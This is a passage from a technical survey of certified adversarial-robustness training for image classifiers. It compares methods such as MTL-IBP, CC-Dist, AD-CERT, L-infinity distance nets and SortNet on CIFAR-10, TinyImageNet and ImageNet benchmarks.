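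TAPS needs a separate attack for each class, because the hidden values that favour one wrong class may not favour another. Mao and colleagues' TAPS network took about 31 hours to train, compared with seven for SABR on the same kind of machine. The TAPS network had a clean accuracy of 74.44% and a certified accuracy of 61.27%.

STAPS starts from SABR's small box instead of the full ball. At 2/255, this extra loosening raises clean accuracy to 77.05% and certified accuracy to 64.21%. The attacked part of the network contains only one ReLU layer in STAPS, compared with five in TAPS.

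### Weighted mixes

De Palma and colleagues asked whether such elaborate combinations were necessary. Their MTL-IBP, named after multi-task learning, takes a weighted average of the loss at an attack point and the interval loss:

$$L_{\text{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{cert}}$$

The weight α has no connection with the slopes in α-CROWN. Their CC-IBP (for "convex combinations") averages the margins first and then computes a single loss. If m_j is the margin over rival class j and the underlined version is its interval bound, the loss is

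$$L_{\text{CC}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-\left[(1-\alpha)\,m_j(x_{\text{adv}})+\alpha\,\underline m_j\right]}\Big)$$

CROWN-IBP also averages two margins, but both are valid lower bounds. CC-IBP replaces one of them with the margin at an attack point and keeps the weight constant throughout training.

Suppose there is one rival class, with a margin of 1 at the attack point and an interval bound of −5, and α is 0.01. CC-IBP takes a weighted average of the margins, 0.94, and its loss is 0.33. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses, 0.31 and 5.01, and its loss is 0.36. De Palma and colleagues proved that, for the same α, the MTL-IBP loss is never below the CC-IBP loss when the underlying loss is convex, as cross-entropy is.

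The gradients differ more. In the example, a slight improvement in the interval bound lowers the MTL-IBP loss about 3.5 times as much as the CC-IBP loss. Once the averaged margin is positive, CC-IBP does little to improve the bound, whereas MTL-IBP still penalises a bad bound almost in full, scaled by α. This may be why De Palma's later experiments at 2/255 use a smaller weight for MTL-IBP (0.004) than for CC-IBP (0.01).

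The first section included a network that Mao and colleagues trained with both attacks and interval bounds. They used MTL-IBP with an interval weight of 0.01, and the network reached 78.82% clean accuracy and 64.41% certified accuracy. Even at this weight, the interval loss can be large enough to influence training on images whose bounds are very loose. At 2/255, MTL-IBP also runs its attack over a ball with twice that radius, so the attack part of the loss can exceed the true worst-case loss within 2/255.

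### Expressive losses

De Palma and colleagues proposed that these methods work well for a common reason, which they called expressivity. A family of losses with a parameter α is expressive if

$$L_0=L_{\text{adv}},\qquad L_1=L_{\text{cert}},\qquad L_{\text{adv}}\le L_\alpha\le L_{\text{cert}}$$

and L_α rises continuously as α goes from 0 to 1. A single setting can then select any compromise between adversarial training and interval training. MTL-IBP and CC-IBP satisfy the definition, as does SABR with λ in the role of α. So does a third mix, Exp-IBP, which averages the logarithms of the two losses. TAPS has no such continuous setting, because the boundary between its two parts can move only by whole layers.

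If α is too small, even a complete verifier runs out of time on the trained network. Raising α too far lowers accuracy to improve interval bounds that a strong verifier doesn't need. Weaker verifiers therefore need a larger α, and the best value also tends to rise with the perturbation budget.

Müller and colleagues had instead attributed SABR's success to a more precise estimate of the worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested that explanation by varying α in SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, and found that a more precise estimate did not necessarily give a better network. The benchmark results are also hard to reconcile with this explanation, since TAPS was designed for precision but certifies fewer images at 2/255 than SABR or MTL-IBP. A precise estimate of the loss measures how robust the network is, but certified accuracy also depends on how easily a verifier can prove that robustness.

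### Sound certificates from unsound losses

The losses of SABR, TAPS, STAPS, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP can all be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates come from a verifier, which computes valid bounds for the trained weights over the entire ball, whatever loss was used in training. If training missed adversarial examples in part of the ball, the verifier will either find a counterexample there or fail to certify the image, which can lower certified accuracy but does not produce a false certificate.

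Mao and colleagues checked the same CIFAR-10 networks with three verifiers of increasing strength. The table gives the percentage of test images each verifier certified, along with clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. MN-BaB is the branch-and-bound verifier.

| Training | Clean | Under attack | IBP | CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
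| TAPS | 74.44 | 62.62 | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 66.09 | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

For the MTL-IBP network, interval bounds certify only 62 images, while branch and bound certifies 6,441. Without modern verifiers, this network would look far worse than the one trained with IBP. Training still needed the interval loss, since verifiers certify almost nothing on CIFAR-10 networks trained only against attacks. Even a small interval weight keeps most ReLUs stable. According to interval bounds, at most 3.42% of the MTL-IBP network's neurons are unstable, compared with 1.26% for IBP.

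Certifying the MTL-IBP network took about 75 hours, roughly twice as long as certifying the IBP network. For 328 images, the attack failed but the verifier produced no certificate. The choice of branch-and-bound verifier seems to matter little. In one comparison at this budget, MN-BaB and OVAL gave different results on only 15 of the 10,000 images.

Differences in certified accuracy between the best training methods are also small. Over three runs with different random seeds, MTL-IBP averaged 64.00%, STAPS 63.96% and SABR 63.62%, with standard deviations between 0.22 and 0.37 points. MTL-IBP has a clearer lead in clean accuracy, averaging 78.91% against 77.82% for SABR and 76.88% for STAPS.

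The networks also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six networks, the five in the table and one trained with CROWN-IBP. All six lacked a certificate for the same 2,350 test images. If their failures had been independent, we would expect about 35 such images. Some images seem to be difficult for every current method of this kind.

### Copying a robust teacher's features

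Adversarially trained networks remain about ten points more accurate on clean images than those trained with MTL-IBP. Two methods from 2026 try to transfer some of that advantage through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both, the teacher is an adversarially trained CNN7 whose weights stay fixed while the student trains.

De Palma's CC-Dist copies features, the values that enter the last layer. It adds a second term to the CC-IBP loss:

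$$L_{\text{CC-Dist}}=L_{\text{CC}}+\frac{5}{w}\sum_{i=1}^{w}\max\Big\{(\underline h_i-t_i)^2,\ (\overline h_i-t_i)^2\Big\}$$

Here w is the number of features and tᵢ is the teacher's value for feature i on the clean image. The two h's are the ends of a range for the student's value. CC-Dist finds this range by moving the student's feature at the attack point a fraction α of the way towards each of its interval bounds. Suppose the feature is 1 at the attack point, its interval runs from 0 to 6, and α is 0.01. The range is then 0.99 to 1.05. If the teacher's value is 1.2, its distance from the farther end is 0.21, so the feature adds 0.21² to the sum.

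The student thus learns to produce the teacher's clean features even under attack, while the CC-IBP part of the loss keeps it verifiable. The student's last layer can still differ from the teacher's, which De Palma suggests may explain why copying features worked better than copying scores in an experiment with the same teacher. Copying features, as CC-Dist does, gave 81.55% clean accuracy and 64.60% certified accuracy, compared with 80.61% and 63.65% for copying scores.

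De Palma repeated the main comparison six times. The table gives the averages with 95% confidence intervals.

| Training | Clean (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 79.83 ± 0.29 | 69.03 ± 0.31 | 63.51 ± 0.25 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 ± 0.15 | 70.62 ± 0.17 | 64.43 ± 0.24 |

The intervals do not overlap on any of the three measures, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the improvement. But they do not cover errors from tuning, and De Palma followed the field's usual practice of choosing settings on the test set. The settings for CC-IBP came from earlier work that also chose them on the test set, and both methods used the same α.

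Adding similar feature terms to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R raised average clean accuracy by 1.4 to 1.8 points over four runs each. Average certified accuracy rose by 0.8 to 0.9 points, but the confidence intervals overlapped for SABR and IBP-R. Training the teacher adds about 14% to the training time of CC-Dist. De Palma estimates that verification takes about 55% longer than for CC-IBP.

### Copying a teacher's probabilities

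AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, copies the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the classes. Its loss resembles that of MTL-IBP, but the attack part no longer uses the correct label:

$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{cert}}$$

P_t(x) is the teacher's set of probabilities for the clean image, and P_s(x_adv) is the student's for the attacked one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two sets differ and is zero only when they agree. The interval loss still uses the correct label and does not involve the teacher.

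Melis and colleagues point out that this gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns a probability of 0.8 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog", the first term is smallest when the student's score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by log 8, or about 2.1. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. They suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother, though their experiments do not isolate this effect.

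The attacked image is essential to the first term. In tests without the interval loss, students that matched the teacher's probabilities only on clean images reached 89.89% clean accuracy but 30.72% under AutoAttack. Students that matched them on attacked images reached 73.62% under AutoAttack, slightly better than the teacher's 72.41%. CC-Dist is less sensitive to this choice because its CC-IBP part already includes an attack. When De Palma compared features only on clean images, clean accuracy was 81.52% and certified accuracy 64.50%, almost the same as with the full method.

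AD-CERT reached 79.21% clean accuracy and 65.08% certified accuracy. It certified 48 more test images than De Palma's first CC-Dist run, but its clean accuracy was 2.34 points lower. The certified figures come from different verifiers, with limits of 1,000 seconds per image for AD-CERT and 600 seconds for CC-Dist. Melis and colleagues report repeated runs at 8/255 but not at 2/255, so it is hard to tell how much of the 48-image lead would remain with a different random seed.

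AD-CERT does not satisfy the definition of an expressive loss because, with α at 0, it measures disagreement with the teacher instead of the adversarial loss on the correct label. Lowering α nevertheless had the familiar effect in a test on TinyImageNet: clean accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. Having a continuous range of compromises may therefore matter more than the exact losses at its two ends.

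### Comparing the two in one library

Melis and colleagues compared the methods more directly by training both in Mao and colleagues' software library, with the same teacher, settings and verifier. They also tried RSLAD-CERT, a variant of AD-CERT in which the student matches the teacher on both clean and attacked images. The last row of the table gives De Palma's own result for CC-Dist.

| Method | Trained by | Clean (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | Certified (%) |
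|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21 | 68.38 | 65.20 |
| RSLAD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.87 | 68.27 | 64.36 |
| CC-Dist | Melis and colleagues | 81.04 | 69.97 | 59.80 |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.60 |

In this comparison, AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by 5.40 points in certified accuracy, but CC-Dist also did 4.80 points worse than in De Palma's experiments. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist's settings and teacher could reduce the gap. They ran CC-Dist with the settings chosen for AD-CERT, although the shared settings they consider most important, the interval weight and the penalty on large weights, were the same as De Palma's. They conclude that the main remaining difference is the teacher.

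The teacher may not explain the whole shortfall. Melis and colleagues tested both methods with four teachers at 8/255, and the certified accuracy of CC-Dist varied only from 33.75% to 34.81%. The choice of teacher could matter more at 2/255, where they did not run this test. The two implementations also differ in batch normalisation, for which De Palma computes the statistics from attacked images during most of training.

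The CC-Dist network in the shared library was nearly as accurate under attack as De Palma's. Most of the shortfall came from predictions that withstood the attack but that the verifier could not prove robust. Certified accuracy was about 10 points below accuracy under attack, compared with 6 in De Palma's run. A larger interval weight might recover some of these certificates while lowering clean accuracy. The comparison shows that AD-CERT works better than CC-Dist with the settings Melis and colleagues chose, but it does not establish that copying probabilities is better than copying features when each method is tuned separately.

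## CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and networks built from L-infinity distances

At 2/255, mixing attacks with interval bounds raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than eight points over plain IBP. At 8/255, almost all of that advantage disappears. When Mao and colleagues tuned each method separately, five of them reached nearly the same certified accuracy.

| Training | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
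| IBP | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| TAPS | 49.96 | 35.25 |
| STAPS | 51.49 | 35.11 |
| SABR | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 |

The certified accuracies differ by at most 30 test images out of 10,000. The newer losses still improve clean accuracy, with MTL-IBP almost six points above plain IBP. Attacks on these networks show that a better verifier could raise the certified accuracy of any of them by at most 0.77 points. AD-CERT, the distillation method of Melis and colleagues, reached 35.84% in 2026.

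Kaulen and colleagues also found that MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP perform about equally well at 8/255. Tuning on a validation set instead of the test set almost always gave worse results. They conclude that earlier published results are substantially inflated, so even 35% may be too high.

SortNet, a different kind of network from 2022, does better, certifying 40.39% of the test images, and 41.78% when its training set includes generated images. No higher deterministic figure seems to have appeared since. De Palma left 8/255 out of a comparison of ReLU training methods because Lipschitz-based methods, which include SortNet, are "the unquestioned state-of-the-art" there.

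### A neuron that measures distance

The weighted sum in an ordinary neuron can amplify a perturbation by up to the sum of its absolute weights, which can be large with thousands of inputs. Bohang Zhang, Liwei Wang and others at Peking University (a different group from Huan Zhang's, which developed CROWN) replaced the weighted sum with a distance. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, defined the new neuron as

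$$u(x)=\max_i |x_i-w_i|+b$$

The weights w now describe a point, and the neuron measures how far the input is from that point in the L-infinity norm. Suppose the weights are 0.2 and 0.9, the inputs are 0.5 and 0.4, and b is 0. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.5, so the output is the larger one, 0.5. If each input can move by up to 0.1, neither gap can change by more than 0.1, so the output stays between 0.4 and 0.6. With 3,072 inputs, the output would still change by at most 0.1. Taking absolute values and a maximum is already nonlinear, so the neuron needs no ReLU.

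Stacking these neurons in layers does not amplify the perturbation. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, no output of the first layer changes by more than ε. The same bound then holds for each later layer, up to the class scores, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz in the L-infinity norm.

In the worst case, the score of the correct class falls by ε and a rival's rises by ε, so the margin falls by at most 2ε. The network's prediction is therefore certified whenever

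$$m(x)>2\varepsilon$$

At 8/255, the margin must exceed 16/255, or about 0.063. If the correct class scores −0.40 and its closest rival −0.48, the margin is 0.08 and the certificate holds. If the rival scores −0.45, the margin is 0.05, which is enough only for budgets below 0.025, or about 6.4/255. Scores are negative because a smaller distance counts as a better match. Verification requires only running the network once and subtracting two numbers.

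### Room for a good classifier

In principle, such a strict limit still allows accurate classification. Zhang and colleagues proved that distance nets can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded domain as closely as desired. A follow-up paper, *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), gave a more direct argument for classification.

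They rely on images of different classes being far apart. In CIFAR-10, any two images with different labels differ by more than 0.21 in at least one colour value, nearly seven times the budget of 8/255. A distance net can use this with one hidden neuron per training image. Each neuron has its image as its weights, so it outputs the distance from the input to that image. The output layer then finds the smallest distance for each class. It can do this with a maximum because subtracting a large constant from each distance before taking absolute values turns the smallest distance into the largest value.

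The result is a nearest-neighbour classifier. On a training image, the correct class has distance 0 and every other class has a distance of more than 0.21. This margin exceeds the required 0.063, so the network has 100% certified accuracy on its training set.

This network memorises its training images, and the theorem does not cover new ones. The group's first paper bounds the robust error on new images, but one term in the bound grows with the depth times the square of the width, divided by the square root of the number of training images. For six layers of 5,120 neurons and 50,000 images, that term is about 700,000, ignoring constant factors. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about networks of the size they trained.

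### Training with sparse gradients

Taking the maximum makes distance neurons stable but also hard to train. Only the input farthest from its weight affects the output, so the gradient for a neuron with 5,120 inputs typically has a single nonzero entry. When Zhang and colleagues trained a distance net directly, each pass through the training set updated less than 1% of the weights.

They therefore began training with a smoother distance:

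$$u_p(x)=\Big(\sum_i |x_i-w_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}+b$$

With p = 8, every gap contributes to the output and receives a gradient. As p grows, the largest gap dominates. Training raises p gradually from 8 to 1,000 and finishes with the true maximum, so the certificate applies to a network that computes exact L-infinity distances.

Other standard techniques also needed changes:

- **Normalisation.** Distances are never negative, so outputs drift upwards from layer to layer. Batch normalisation would correct this, but it also rescales the values, which breaks the 1-Lipschitz property. Zhang and colleagues kept only the step that subtracts the mean.
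- **Initial weights.** Deeper distance nets at first fitted the training data worse than shallow ones. Setting one weight of each neuron to −10 makes the matching gap the largest, so the neuron initially passes one input straight through, apart from a constant that the mean subtraction removes.
- **Weight decay.** The usual penalty on the sum of squared weights has little connection with the size of a maximum. They replaced it with a penalty based on the same p as the neuron.

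This network certified 33.30% at 8/255, less than the IBP networks above. Replacing its last layer with a small ordinary network raised the figure to 35.42%. In this hybrid, perturbing the input by at most ε changes each feature from the distance layers by at most ε, so interval bounds can certify the ordinary part for input perturbations of up to ε.

### A loss that works with the smoother distance

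Nothing about the architecture prevented a better result. Zhang and colleagues found the problem in the loss, which was the hinge loss:

$$L_{\text{hinge}}=\max(0,\ \theta-m(x))$$

The loss pushes each margin up to a threshold θ and then stops. Certification at 8/255 needs a margin of 16/255 (about 0.063), but the original threshold was 80/255, and smaller thresholds lowered accuracy even on the training images. At the end of training, only 1.62% of the training images had reached the threshold. For the rest, the loss falls at a constant rate as the margin grows, so raising a margin from 0.20 to 0.21 lowers the loss as much as raising one from 0.06 to 0.07, although only the second change gains a certificate.

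The smoother distance causes this. If all 5,120 inputs of a neuron have a gap of 0.5, the true distance is 0.5, but the version with p = 8 gives about 1.45. If every gap grows by 0.1, the output grows by 0.29 instead of 0.1. These factors multiply over six layers, so the scores can change up to 568 times as fast as the input. A margin that looks safe early in training may provide almost no robustness. When p rises, the margins collapse, and by then the gradients are too sparse for training to restore them.

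The new loss combines two terms:

$$L=\lambda\,L_{\text{CE}}(s\cdot f(x),y)+\min\Big(1,\ \max\big(0,\,1-\tfrac{m(x)}{\theta}\big)\Big)$$

L_CE is cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding larger margins with no threshold. Training also learns the factor s, because a 1-Lipschitz network cannot enlarge its own scores to suit the loss. The second term is a hinge loss capped at 1. It is constant for misclassified images, so it gives them no gradient, and training concentrates on images that it can still certify. The weight λ falls towards 0 as p rises, so the dominant term shifts from cross-entropy to the hinge loss during training.

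With the same architecture, certified accuracy rose from 33.30% to 40.06%, while clean accuracy fell from 56.80% to 54.30%. All 20 tested combinations of starting and final λ gave certified accuracy above 39%, so the result does not depend on finely tuned values of λ.

### Why ordinary 1-Lipschitz networks fail

Earlier 1-Lipschitz networks performed poorly in the L-infinity norm. GroupSort, for example, replaces the ReLU with an operation that sorts small groups of values. It classified 97% of MNIST images correctly but certified only 2% at a perturbation radius of 0.3. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) traced such failures to the weighted sum.

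Designers make an ordinary layer 1-Lipschitz in the L-infinity norm by requiring the absolute values of each neuron's weights to add up to at most 1. This makes it hard for a neuron to respond strongly to any one of many inputs. Logical OR requires such a response because it is true if at least one of d inputs is 1. In a dataset of the all-zero input and the d inputs that contain a single 1, inputs with different labels are a distance of 1 apart, so a certified radius of 1/2 is possible. The 1-Lipschitz function max(x₁, …, x_d) achieves this radius with a threshold of 1/2.

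An ordinary 1-Lipschitz network can't come close. Each neuron has a total, which is the sum of how far its value at each of the d single-1 inputs differs from its value at the all-zero input. For an input coordinate, this total is 1. A weighted sum whose absolute weights add up to at most 1 cannot have a larger total than the largest among the values it combines, and a 1-Lipschitz activation function cannot increase a total. Each of the two class scores therefore has a total of at most 1, and the gap between them has a total of at most 2.

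For at least one single-1 input, then, the gap changes by no more than 2/d. That change has to provide a positive margin on both sides, so one of the two margins is at most 1/d. The certified radius is half the margin, which gives

$$\text{certified radius}\ \le\ \frac{1}{2d}$$

Zhang and colleagues proved the same limit for every non-constant Boolean function that depends only on how many inputs are 1. With 3,072 inputs, as in CIFAR-10, the limit is about 0.00016, or one twenty-fourth of 1/255. CIFAR-10 is not a Boolean dataset, but the example shows how much robustness a 1-Lipschitz network can lose when it must rely on weighted sums.

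A single distance neuron can compute the maximum of its inputs. If every input is between 0 and 1 and every weight is −1, the gap between each input and its weight is xᵢ + 1, and adding a bias of −1 to the largest gap gives max xᵢ. Two layers of distance neurons can represent any Boolean function and any order statistic, such as the third-largest value in a list.

GroupSort can also compute a maximum, but the practical version sorts only pairs, so it needs many layers to compare all the inputs. A network with nine or fewer layers that approximates the maximum of MNIST's 784 inputs must be wrong by at least 0.25 somewhere. Earlier networks of this kind had at most four layers.

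### Sorted inputs and random masks

SortNet, from the same 2022 paper, uses all the gaps between inputs and biases, whereas the distance neuron uses only the largest. Each SortNet neuron shifts its inputs by its own biases, takes absolute values, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and computes a weighted sum of the sorted list. Changing every input by up to ε changes the value at each position in the sorted list by at most ε, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so the neuron is still 1-Lipschitz and the same certificate applies.

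Unlike the weights of an ordinary neuron, these apply to ranks rather than particular inputs, so the first weight always multiplies the largest value. A neuron that puts all its weight on the first rank is a distance neuron.

Sorting 5,120 values for every neuron would make training slow. Zhang and colleagues avoided it by fixing the weights as a geometric series, in which the k-th largest value a₍ₖ₎ has weight (1 − ρ)ρᵏ⁻¹:

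$$\sum_{k}(1-\rho)\rho^{k-1}a_{(k)}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i s_i a_i\Big]$$

Each sᵢ on the right is independently 1 with probability 1 − ρ and 0 otherwise. Training can therefore set randomly chosen values to zero and take the maximum of the rest.

Suppose the values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and ρ is 0.5. The weighted sum is 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.025 = 0.575. With random masks, the result is the largest value kept, which is 0.8 half the time, 0.6 a quarter of the time and 0.2 an eighth of the time. If the mask removes all three, the result is 0. The average is again 0.575. This works only because the absolute values are never negative. The masks also add noise to training, which may reduce overfitting.

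On one graphics card, a pass through the CIFAR-10 training set took 14 seconds for SortNet and 70 seconds for Shi and colleagues' version of IBP. But SortNet needs many passes, and the 3,000 used in one later study would take about 12 hours at that speed. Certifying the whole test set took eight seconds.

At 8/255, SortNet certified 40.39% of test images, only 33 more than the improved distance net. Most of the lead over ReLU networks at this budget therefore comes from the distance neuron and the new loss, and sorting adds only a little.

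### Generated training images

SortNet's remaining weakness seems to be overfitting. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) added generated images to its training data. The images came from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures step by step. This model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so the method used no outside photographs. In each pass, 70% of the training images were generated and 30% were real.

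The table shows certified accuracy at 8/255 for SortNet with and without dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting by setting randomly chosen values to zero during training.

| SortNet | Passes | Real images only (%) | 1 million generated (%) | 10 million generated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 3,000 | 39.72 | 41.23 | 41.32 |
| With dropout | 6,000 | 39.05 | 40.70 | 40.65 |
| Without dropout | 3,000 | 37.44 | 41.51 | 41.41 |
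| Without dropout | 6,000 | 36.50 | 41.76 | 41.78 |

With real images only, removing dropout or training for longer lowered certified accuracy. With generated images, removing dropout helped, and the longest run without it gave the best result. This is good evidence that overfitting had limited SortNet's accuracy. The effect was larger on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many real images per class. SortNet's certified accuracy there rose from 9.20% to 17.28%.

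Increasing the number of generated images from one million to ten million made almost no difference to SortNet's certified accuracy. The best two results in the table differ by two test images. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%, but SortNet did not show that pattern in this range.

Generated images might also help ReLU networks, so it is fairer to compare the 35% plateau with the 40.39% that SortNet reaches when trained only on real images. This reduces the lead over AD-CERT from six points to about 4.5.

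### Do impossibility theorems explain the plateau?

Zhang and colleagues argue that distance nets have a fundamental advantage over ReLU networks certified with interval bounds. They cite *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021), which proves that for any network that classifies just three points, interval analysis fails to prove some valid specification over those points. The paper proves a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below the largest possible one, there is a finite set of points that no such network can classify with an interval certificate at that radius.

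In the three-point theorem, the order of the choices matters. The network comes first, and the specification that defeats it comes afterwards. If the budget is fixed in advance and the classes are more than 2ε apart, a ReLU network with two hidden layers can fit any finite dataset with perfect interval certificates. For each training image xᵢ, let the first layer measure how far the input lies outside the ball around that image:

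$$s_i(x)=\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(x_k-x_{ik}-\varepsilon)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_{ik}-x_k-\varepsilon)$$

Both terms are 0 for every k throughout the ball around xᵢ, and interval bounds give exactly 0. In a ball around an image of another class, some term is at least δ, where δ is the distance between the classes minus 2ε. The second layer computes ReLU(1 − sᵢ/δ), which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Summing these values within each class gives the correct class a score of at least 1 and every other class 0.

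On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the classes are more than 0.21 apart, this network would be enormous and useless on new images. The same objection applies to the nearest-neighbour network used to show what distance nets can do. Both kinds of network can reach perfect certified accuracy on the training set, but the distance net needs far fewer neurons.

The limit of 1/(2d) does not apply to these ReLU networks either, because it assumes that every layer is 1-Lipschitz. An ordinary ReLU network can compute ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5) for each coordinate of an input to the OR problem and add up the results. For any budget below 0.5, interval bounds prove that this sum is 0 throughout the ball around the all-zero input and positive throughout the other balls.

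Tighter relaxations also have limits. Maximilian Baader and others proved in 2024 that for some simple functions of several inputs, such as the maximum of two numbers, relaxing one neuron at a time cannot always give exact bounds, whichever ReLU network computes the function. For instance, one network computes max(x, y) as y + ReLU(x − y). With both inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation allows values up to 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. A certificate does not need exact bounds, but a distance neuron avoids this error, which may make it easier to train.

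These theorems apply as much to MNIST and to CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where ReLU networks are ahead, as to CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Distance nets gained almost seven points from a new loss, with no change in what they could represent. Zhang and colleagues note that networks trained with relaxations often lose a lot of accuracy even on training images, which suggests that training fails to find good networks that exist. The theorems may describe part of the difficulty, but they do not imply a ceiling near 35%.

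### Smaller and larger budgets

The table compares certified accuracy across perturbation budgets. The IBP figures come from Mao and colleagues, except the one at 16/255, which is from Shi and colleagues' method. The SortNet figure for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is from a version with a small ordinary network on top.

| Dataset and budget | Improved distance net (%) | SortNet (%) | IBP (%) | AD-CERT (%) |
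|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95 | 98.14 | 98.26 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.20 | 93.40 | 93.80 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 54.12 | 56.94 | 55.99 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.06 | 40.39 | 35.28 | 35.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 29.04 | – | 24.48 | – |

SortNet leads only at the larger CIFAR-10 budgets. On MNIST, a retuned IBP network does slightly better, even at 0.3. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet is about one point ahead of IBP but eight points behind AD-CERT.

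Lower clean accuracy accounts for much of SortNet's shortfall at 2/255. SortNet classifies only 67.72% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 79.21% for AD-CERT. Even if SortNet certified every image it classifies correctly, its certified accuracy would exceed AD-CERT's by less than three points. At 8/255, SortNet's clean accuracy of 54.84% is slightly higher than AD-CERT's 53.69%, and SortNet certifies a larger share of the images it classifies correctly.

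Zhang and colleagues suggest that when the allowed perturbation is very small, a distance net gains little from being 1-Lipschitz, while its problems with optimisation and generalisation remain. The output of a 1-Lipschitz network has to change slowly everywhere, but a certificate at 2/255 requires stability only in a small ball around each image. A ReLU network's output can change much faster between these balls. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the difference in architecture. The distance nets and SortNet are fully connected, whereas CNN7 uses convolutions, which apply the same small filter across the image and usually suit photographs better. Zhang and colleagues list convolutional designs as an open direction for SortNet.

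At 16/255, the certificate requires a margin of about 0.125. The improved distance net had a certified accuracy of 29.04% and a clean accuracy of 48.50%. The IBP network's certified accuracy was 4.6 points lower, a gap similar to the one at 8/255, but its clean accuracy was only 36.65%, and that gap had grown to almost 12 points. The new loss also mattered more than at 8/255. With the original hinge loss, the same distance net certified 19.28%, less than IBP.

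## TinyImageNet and downscaled ImageNet at 1/255

Certifying a CIFAR-10 image requires nine positive margins, one for each rival class, while a TinyImageNet image requires 199 and a downscaled ImageNet image requires 999. Networks are also much less accurate on these datasets, even with normal training. Mao and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 47.96% for a normally trained CNN7 on TinyImageNet, compared with 91.27% on CIFAR-10. Even if certified training didn't reduce that accuracy and every correct prediction could be certified, the network's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet would be only about 48%.

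Interval bound propagation (IBP) scales easily to more classes because the same bounds on the last hidden layer are used for every class margin, so only the final step grows. This let Gowal and colleagues train with IBP on downscaled ImageNet as early as 2018, reaching 15.96% clean accuracy and 6.13% certified accuracy.

Linear bounds are a bigger problem because CROWN's backward pass carries a separate set of coefficients for each margin. At the input layer, that means about 28,000 coefficients for a CIFAR-10 image (9 × 3,072) and 12 million for a downscaled ImageNet image (999 × 12,288), and the hidden layers need their own coefficients too. CROWN-IBP uses this pass only for the final margins, but its computation still grows in proportion to the number of classes.

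### Loss fusion

Training needs the loss, not the individual margins. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, used this to remove the factor for the number of classes. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of

$$S(x')=1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-m_j(x')}$$

CROWN-IBP finds a lower bound on each margin and puts the bounds into this formula. Loss fusion treats S as the network's only output and finds an upper bound on it in a single backward pass. The loss increases with S, so the logarithm of this bound is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

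The backward pass uses a linear upper bound on each exponential. The exponential is convex, so the line between its end points gives this bound, as it did for the ReLU. Adding the bounds for all the other classes gives one linear function of the margins, which the pass propagates back to the input.

Suppose there are two rivals with margins x and −x, where x lies between −1 and 1. Each margin can fall to −1, so separate bounds give S ≤ 1 + 2e, or about 6.44, and a loss of 1.86. For a margin m, the line above the exponential is about 1.54 − 1.18m. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives S ≤ 4.09 and a loss of 1.41, which is the exact worst case. The separate bounds are looser because they use −1 for both margins, and no input can make both margins −1 at once.

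Xu and colleagues proved that, given the same limits on the margins, the fused bound is never looser than the separate ones. They also suggested setting the slope of the lower line for each unstable ReLU to 0 during training. This guarantees that the linear relaxation is at least as tight as interval bounds, which CROWN's usual choice of slope does not guarantee.

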